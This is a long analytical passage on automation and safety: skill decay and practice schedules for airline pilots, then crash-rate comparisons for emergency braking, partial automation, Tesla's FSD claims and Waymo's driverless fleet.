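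Casner and colleagues suggest that flying by hand while following a flight director is probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp, because the pilot can follow that one display and neglect the rest. They also warn that their encouraging results for hand skills apply to pilots who learned those skills thoroughly at the start, so the results don't justify teaching new airline pilots less hand-flying.

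Practising failures helps only if the practice resembles real failures. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in airline training handled the three staged failures no better than pilots who didn't. The training may have covered only a few familiar faults. BEA recommended regular hand-flown stall exercises, including at high altitude, and surprises in simulator scenarios. It based these recommendations on one accident, not on a trial of such training, but they fit Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's finding that people checked an aid more thoroughly after experiencing its failures in training.

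There is good evidence that cheaper computer-based simulators can maintain navigation and diagnosis skills, so practising them doesn't always require a full simulator. Pilots can also keep thinking skills in use during automated flight, for instance by estimating where the descent should begin and comparing their estimate with the computer's. Crews are already supposed to do this, but nobody knows whether they can keep it up with a system that seldom fails.

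Scheduled manual work is harder to justify in medicine because patients go without the aid. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes a meta-analysis in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies where doctors found an adenoma from 36.7% to 44.7%. A clinic could have doctors practise on recorded examinations instead.

A clinic that still does some examinations without AI can use them to watch for a loss of skill, but only across the whole department. It would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of spotting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. A single doctor who did 100 in each period would show a fall at least that large about one time in six by chance, even if their skill had not changed.

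### Handing tasks back for short periods

Adaptive automation moves tasks between the person and the machine as they work. The machine may take over a task when the person is busy and return it when things are quiet, which should keep the person involved and in practice.

In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues tested short cycles of manual and automated control. Twenty-four young adults did the tracking, gauge and fuel tasks from the complacency experiment by hand for ten minutes. For 18 of them, software then took over one of the tasks for ten minutes before returning it, and the whole cycle ran four times. The other six were a comparison group and never had automation.

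In one experiment, people monitored gauges better while software did the tracking, though this benefit shrank with practice. When they took a task back, they performed about as well as before, with no lasting decline. This shows that people can cope with frequent handovers, but ten minutes is too short for a skill to fade, so the experiment doesn't show how they would cope after months of automation. The researchers left the effects of longer cycles as an open question.

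In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy found that a short manual period can also improve monitoring. People supervised automated engine gauges while doing two other tasks, and caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then watched the gauges without automation for ten minutes. After the automation came back, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had no manual period. The experiment measured this benefit only over the rest of the session, so it can't show how often someone needs manual work to keep a skill for years.

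### A worked schedule: a long-haul first officer

Suppose an airline wants a practice schedule for a first officer (copilot) who flies long routes and already has sound hand-flying skills. The evidence helps the airline choose what the pilot should practise, but the airline has to use judgement to set most of the intervals between sessions.

| Practice | How often | What the evidence supports | What is judgement |
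|---|---|---|---|
| Fly an approach by hand without the flight director | Monthly | Practice and training affect hand-flying, and following a flight director is probably not enough | The interval |
| Navigate without the flight computer or map, on a desktop simulator | 30 minutes every two months | Thinking skills had deteriorated after four months without practice | Halving the four months for safety, and the 30 minutes |
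| Handle an unannounced failure in a full simulator, including some at cruising height | Twice a year, with a different failure each time | Familiar exercises did not prepare the Air France crew | The interval and the number of failures |
| Estimate the descent point before looking at the computer's answer | Every flight | Pilots whose minds wandered less made fewer navigation errors | That this habit preserves the skill |

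The monthly hand-flown approach may be the hardest item to fit in. The Air France copilot made 16 landings in six months, so six hand-flown approaches would take up more than a third of them. An airline could move some to the simulator, and should allow the rest only in good weather and light traffic. In Casner's simulator, pilots strayed from their assigned speed on 8% of arrival assignments when using the autopilot and on 15% to 23% when flying by hand, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

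The airline should test each pilot before the schedule starts and every six months after that, using routes and failures the pilot hasn't practised. If navigation errors increase, it should shorten the two-month interval. For instrument failures, the examiner should record whether the pilot compared the other instruments and kept the aircraft under control. Noticing the fault should not be enough to pass, because all 12 pilots who followed the faulty altimeter away from their assigned height had noticed it.

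## Judging safety from crash data for supervised and driverless cars

Attention, takeover times and skill matter because they affect how often people get hurt, which crash records measure more directly. But crash counts are easy to misread. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The company was adding cars during that time, so the increase alone doesn't establish whether a mile in a Waymo became more dangerous. The counts also include crashes in which the Waymo was standing still, as it was in 82 of the 186 reported in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

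### What a fair comparison needs

A useful crash rate is the number of crashes of a stated severity divided by the miles driven with the system on. Two such rates are comparable only if several other factors also match.

| What has to match | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Severity | The side that counts only its worst crashes looks safer |
| Roads | The side that drives more on motorways looks safer |
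| Vehicle age | Newer cars have better safety equipment, whatever is steering them |
| Drivers | Cautious owners crash less in any car |
| Use of the system | Miles with the system off hide its effect, good or bad |

Road type alone can make a large difference to crash rates. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) notes that American interstates accounted for 26% of all miles driven in 2021 but only 10% of crashes. Other roads therefore had about three times as many crashes per mile.

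A company's crash rate and the national rate also need to use the same unit. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make an average fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

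### Emergency braking

The evidence is strongest for crash-avoidance systems. Carmakers and NHTSA share data through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Its 2025 report, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015–2017 and rose to 52% for 2021–2023.

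Researchers can estimate a driver assistance system's effect on crashes without knowing how far anyone drove, by comparing the crashes it should prevent with control crashes it shouldn't influence. Suppose cars without automatic emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times another vehicle hits them from behind, and cars with it do so 51 times. The system then appears to prevent 49% of crashes into the vehicle ahead. Owners who drive more will have more crashes of both kinds, so the ratio doesn't change.

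A later check using the mileage of individual vehicles gave a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from the control-crash method, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. The reduction was 55% for rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries, and close to 60% in newer models.

The PARTS data don't show whether automatic braking was switched on when a crash happened, but this matters little here because most drivers leave it on. The effect is an average over all rear-end crashes, so a driver can't count on the braking to prevent every one. In both BlueCruise crashes, the car failed to brake for a stopped vehicle at night. Other crash-avoidance systems were less effective. Pedestrian emergency braking reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9%, and systems that steer a drifting car back into its lane had small effects that varied with the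 speed limit.

### Partial automation in Nissans and BMWs

In 2021 studies of insurance claims, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the IIHS's sister organisation, found that Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction, even though partial automation ought to add some benefit by holding the gap and the lane position all the time instead of stepping in at the last moment.

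BMWs with emergency braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Cicchino found that BMW had fitted the cars with cruise control with a better braking system, which used a camera as well as radar, so the larger reduction may be due to the brakes rather than cruise control. Adding BMW's partial automation did not reduce claims further.

Insurance claims include many car-park scrapes that partial automation could never prevent, and HLDI couldn't tell what kind of road a crash happened on. Cicchino, of the IIHS, therefore used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 and kept only rear-end and lane-departure crashes. She compared cars with partial automation to cars of the same make with only the matching crash-avoidance system. A rate ratio of 0.75 means 25% fewer crashes per mile, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

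| Car and crash type | Motorway-type roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Cars with ProPILOT had a quarter fewer of these crashes in the first column, but something else about the cars or their owners probably explains the difference. Drivers seldom use partial automation on slow local roads, and below 37 mph ProPILOT centres the car only when it is following another vehicle. If the system were preventing the crashes, the difference should have been smaller or absent on those roads, but the second column shows that it was at least as large.

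Better headlights may explain part of the difference. Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have them, and their advantage in lane-departure crashes was largest in the dark (0.57). But IIHS (2024) estimates that such headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, too little to account for a 43% difference. People who pay extra for driver assistance may also drive more carefully.

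The slow-road test also has a weakness, because Cicchino knew how far the cars had travelled but not on which roads. If ProPILOT owners drove a larger share of their miles on motorways, they would have fewer slow-road crashes per mile driven on all roads, and the study would understate any motorway benefit. For this to explain the whole rear-end result, though, their share of miles on slow roads would have to be little more than half that of other owners, which seems unlikely for people who bought the same model.

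Low use of these systems is another reason to doubt the one-quarter figure. In one study that Cicchino cites, drivers with Volvo's Pilot Assist used it for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. Even if a system prevented every relevant crash while it was on, using it for 20% of miles would reduce the total by only about 20%.

The same arithmetic applies to the BMW result. If a system prevented 30% of crashes while on, and drivers used it for 15% of their miles, equipped cars would have 4.5% fewer crashes. A study with intervals this wide could not detect a benefit or a harm of that size. The cars are also old designs, from model years 2013 to 2017 (BMW) and 2017 to 2019 (Nissan), and nobody recorded whether the automation was on when they crashed.

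Cicchino concluded that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and an earlier comparison of GM cars with and without Super Cruise found no meaningful difference either. The possible gain is modest because only 6% of police-reported US crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstates, and emergency braking already prevents many of those.

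### Tesla's "ten times"

In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer said that a car using Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's partial automation system, was ten times safer than a human driver. The claim was based on how far Teslas using FSD or Autopilot travelled between crashes, compared with the average American vehicle.

Reuters examined the method in May 2026 and found that it compared different kinds of crashes. For its own cars, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag went off. For everyone else, it used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of them too mild to trigger an airbag. The same federal data include airbag crashes. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, compared only airbag crashes, the factor of ten fell to about three, or from 90% fewer crashes per mile to about 67% fewer.

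Benedetti warned that even this doesn't mean the system is three times safer, because other differences remain.

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average vehicle in the United States is 12.8. Newer cars of almost any make are more likely to have emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes over but hits something eight seconds later, Tesla counts that as a crash in manual driving. A 30-second window would include that crash, but it would also include some that have nothing to do with the system. Analysts should see the results for both windows.

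**Roads.** Tesla's own data show that people use FSD mostly on highways. The original claim also included Autopilot, which Tesla intended only for highways.

As in the field studies, drivers decide when the system is on. If they switch it off in complicated traffic, any crashes there count as manual-driving crashes.

Tesla dropped Autopilot from the calculation in November 2025 and now claims that FSD is about seven times safer, but Reuters found that Tesla still compared crashes in which airbags deployed with crashes in which a vehicle was towed. If the same correction applied, the claimed ratio would fall from seven to a little over two.

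Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions about unreported crashes and the mix of vehicles could make its estimate of the US average too high or too low. It still considers the improvement undeniable, and says the most direct comparison is with manually driven Teslas. Electrek reports Tesla's 2026 figures for FSD and the US average, and Internet Info Agency (2026) reports its figures for manual driving, so that comparison can be made.

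| Driving | Miles per major collision | FSD travels this many times farther |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla using FSD | 5.3 million | |
| Tesla driven by hand, active safety systems on | 2.18 million | 2.4 |
| Tesla driven by hand, without them | 860,000 | 6.2 |
| US average, by Tesla's estimate | 660,000 | 8.0 |

On the comparison that Tesla prefers, FSD's advantage is a factor of 2.4, less than a third of the headline figure. This comparison removes most of the difference in vehicle age, but not the effects of the roads, the window or the driver's choice of when to use FSD. Suppose ordinary streets have three times as many crashes per mile as highways, and that 70% of FSD miles are on highways compared with 40% of manual miles. Manual driving would then have 1.4 times as many crashes per mile even if FSD made no difference, and adjusting for this would reduce the advantage from 2.4 to about 1.7.

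The FSD figure is based on 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. With that many collisions, chance could shift the rate by only about 7% either way. The dispute is about what Tesla compares, so more miles won't settle it. Tesla keeps the underlying crash data private, so outsiders can't adjust the comparison themselves.

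Tesla has since given European regulators a more detailed set of studies. One uses driving by about 70,000 customers in five countries between April and August 2026, according to EVwire. Another covers Tesla's engineering fleet, which drove more than 793,000 miles without a collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance", according to Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard. By the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as one such collision every 264,000 miles. The count also leaves out collisions that Tesla attributed to someone else, which an ordinary crash rate would include.

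FSD might well reduce crashes, because an attentive driver with a system also monitoring the road could do better than a driver alone. But the published figures can't separate that benefit from the effect of using FSD in easier driving conditions.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's crash data are easier to judge than those from supervised systems, because nobody can switch the automation off when the road gets difficult. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark built from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways. Waymo then weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

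| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo plots intervals on its charts, but the intervals in the table are rough calculations from its crash counts (about 183, 80 and 3) and treat the benchmark as exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on only three crashes. Even the smallest reduction in that interval is large.

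NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to include them. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and gives almost the same result, which makes it hard to attribute the finding to how people report injuries.

The results by type of crash show where the difference comes from.

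| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's driverless cars have half as many front-to-rear crashes per mile as the human benchmark, but these crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and only 17% of the benchmark's. The shares alone could therefore make driverless cars seem prone to this kind of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares shares because most companies don't publish their mileage. This method can include every company that files reports, but it can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

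A study by the insurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. They had 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so vehicle age seems to explain little of the difference.

Waymo's human benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A comparison with all drivers is right for a city deciding whether driverless taxis would improve on current traffic, but it doesn't show that a Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person.

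### Checks and criticism from outside

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo, so the IIHS's independent study matters more than its smaller size suggests. For that study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of crashes that companies had sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. The uncertainty from chance alone puts that reduction between roughly 59% and 75%.

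The coders may have misjudged which crashes a reasonable person would report, but they would have had to miss about two of every three reportable Waymo crashes to erase the difference. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. This counts against the common suspicion that driverless cars cause rear-end crashes by braking oddly.

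The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered little driving. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect differences in which crashes get reported to the police. If a city's police record few minor crashes, its human drivers look safer than they are.

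Other critics accept the rates but question whether Waymo makes a whole city safer. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) notes that San Francisco counted 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, after Waymo had expanded there. (The article calls this a rise of 2.6%, but it is 0.4%.) By Waymo's own rates, its cars would have avoided roughly 300 injury crashes in the San Francisco area by the end of 2025, spread over several years. City totals are a weak test of a benefit that small, because ordinary changes in traffic could easily hide it.

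The journalist David Zipper makes a stronger objection, that safer cars can still add crashes if they add enough driving, for instance by drawing people off buses and trains. Waymo's cars have about 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. If public transport has almost none, the taxis reduce injuries as long as more than 18% of their miles replace miles that people would otherwise have driven. Miles between passengers don't replace any driving, so they lower that share. Waymo replies that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but that is the wrong threshold, and the company gave Streetsblog no evidence of how much private driving it replaces.

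The record also doesn't show how safe the cars would be in other places. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and none of its five areas gets much snow.

Deaths are too rare to compare yet. Americans suffer about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. At least three fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo, and the company didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. But an analyst can't exclude those crashes unless the human benchmark also excludes drivers who weren't at fault.

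### The people who can still make mistakes

Taking the driver out of the car removes one source of human error, and the largest remaining source is other drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them and hit a stopped Waymo from another direction in 12 more.

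When a Waymo contributed to a crash, it had usually been too cautious. In October 2025, for example, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't equipped for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Drivers went around it safely for more than two minutes before a Honda swerving past hit a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, and two people in it complained of back pain.

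Waymo's safety comparison would leave that crash out even if it covered freeways, because nothing appears to have touched the Waymo. Excluding untouched vehicles is reasonable, since police records don't count them either. But it leaves out a kind of harm that human drivers are less likely to cause than a car that stops when its software can't handle a situation. An approver should ask for a separate count of stops in live traffic and of the crashes around them.

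Remote staff can also make mistakes. When a Waymo car can't interpret a situation, it can request information from a remote assistance agent while it continues to do the driving. This reverses the usual roles in a decision aid, since the person advises and the machine decides. Vigilance is less of a problem for the agents because they don't have to watch for hours. However, they join in the middle of an unusual situation, with little time to learn what led to it, like the operators Bainbridge described. Waymo's crash rates cover all its driverless miles, so they include the effects of any errors these agents make, but they don't measure how often the cars need help or how often the advice is wrong. Waymo says that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice.

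When Tesla's robotaxis started in Austin, according to Reuters, one safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat and others watched remotely, and both could take control. Some of the cars still carried monitors in the spring of 2026. Both the onboard and remote monitors faced the usual difficulties of supervising. The operator in the Tempe crash had the same job but sat in the driver's seat, which is a better position for it.

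Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in roughly their first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimates one crash every 57,000 miles and compares this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average driver. This fourfold difference is biased against the robotaxis because companies must report many small bumps that drivers never would. Tesla's own comparison has the same fault in the other direction. If only 22% of the 14 crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS study, about three would remain, or one every 260,000 miles. The share may be higher now because NHTSA raised its damage threshold in 2025. Three crashes are too few to judge a fleet by, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many more the monitors prevented.

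### Crashes that nobody reports

NHTSA collects these crash reports under its 2021 Standing General Order, which covers driverless systems and partial automation. The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive or how many vehicles they run. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and the other companies don't, so the IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. The IIHS also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records. Teoh and colleagues consider reading every crash description by hand unsustainable as fleets grow.

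Crash data for partial automation can miss crashes because carmakers can report only the ones they know about. Ford learned of one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes from an online forum, nearly two weeks after it happened. NTSB found that the data Ford's cars sent back didn't include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. It also found that carmakers differed in how many crashes they reported and where their information came from, and concluded that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete.

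As a result, a carmaker whose cars automatically report every airbag deployment can appear to have more crashes than one that learns of a crash only when a lawyer writes to it, so these counts are not a sound basis for ranking carmakers. A very low count from a company with many cars on the road is a reason to check how it learns of crashes.

Automatic reporting has gaps too. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out that Tesla's system may receive no data if a crash destroys the car's communications, so the worst crashes are the most likely to be missing (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They also complained that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of its crashes as confidential. They asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, road type and operating conditions, as well as events that aren't crashes, such as blocking an ambulance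 or passing a stopped school bus. NHTSA has described its order as an early warning of defects, not a scorecard. It serves that purpose reasonably well, but companies and their critics both use the reports to judge how safe the cars are.

### Comparing supervised and driverless systems

Waymo's 82% and the IIHS's null result for partial automation don't show that removing the person is what makes a car safe, because the two findings come from different roads. Waymo's comparison covers city streets, where most of its advantage comes from intersections, pedestrians and cyclists. People use partial automation mainly on freeways, which have few of these. No published study compares the two kinds of system on the same roads with the same definition of a crash, and such a study may be some way off. Waymo has driven few miles on freeways, and Arizona Daily Star's *Data* reports that the company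 paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 because of problems around roadworks.

Waymo's record supports the view that a driverless car can have far fewer crashes than human drivers do, given detailed maps, costly sensors, remote staff and a limited area. It doesn't show how safe another company's cars are. Assessing those requires data from their own miles and a benchmark of their own.

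A good record under supervision is no evidence that a system could do without its supervisor. Tesla's figure of 5.3 million miles between major collisions reflects the software and the driver together. If drivers prevent nine of every ten major collisions that FSD would otherwise have, the software alone would have one every 530,000 miles, which is worse than Tesla's own estimate for the average American driver. If they prevent only half, it would have one every 2.65 million miles, which would look excellent. The supervised crash rate is the same in both cases, so a regulator can't use it to tell which is true.

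A carmaker that wants to remove the driver therefore has to study takeovers as well as crashes. It could simulate each takeover to see what the car would have done if nobody had stepped in, and add the resulting collisions to its crash total. It should then drive without a supervisor in a small area and publish the miles, as Waymo did, before claiming that the result holds elsewhere.
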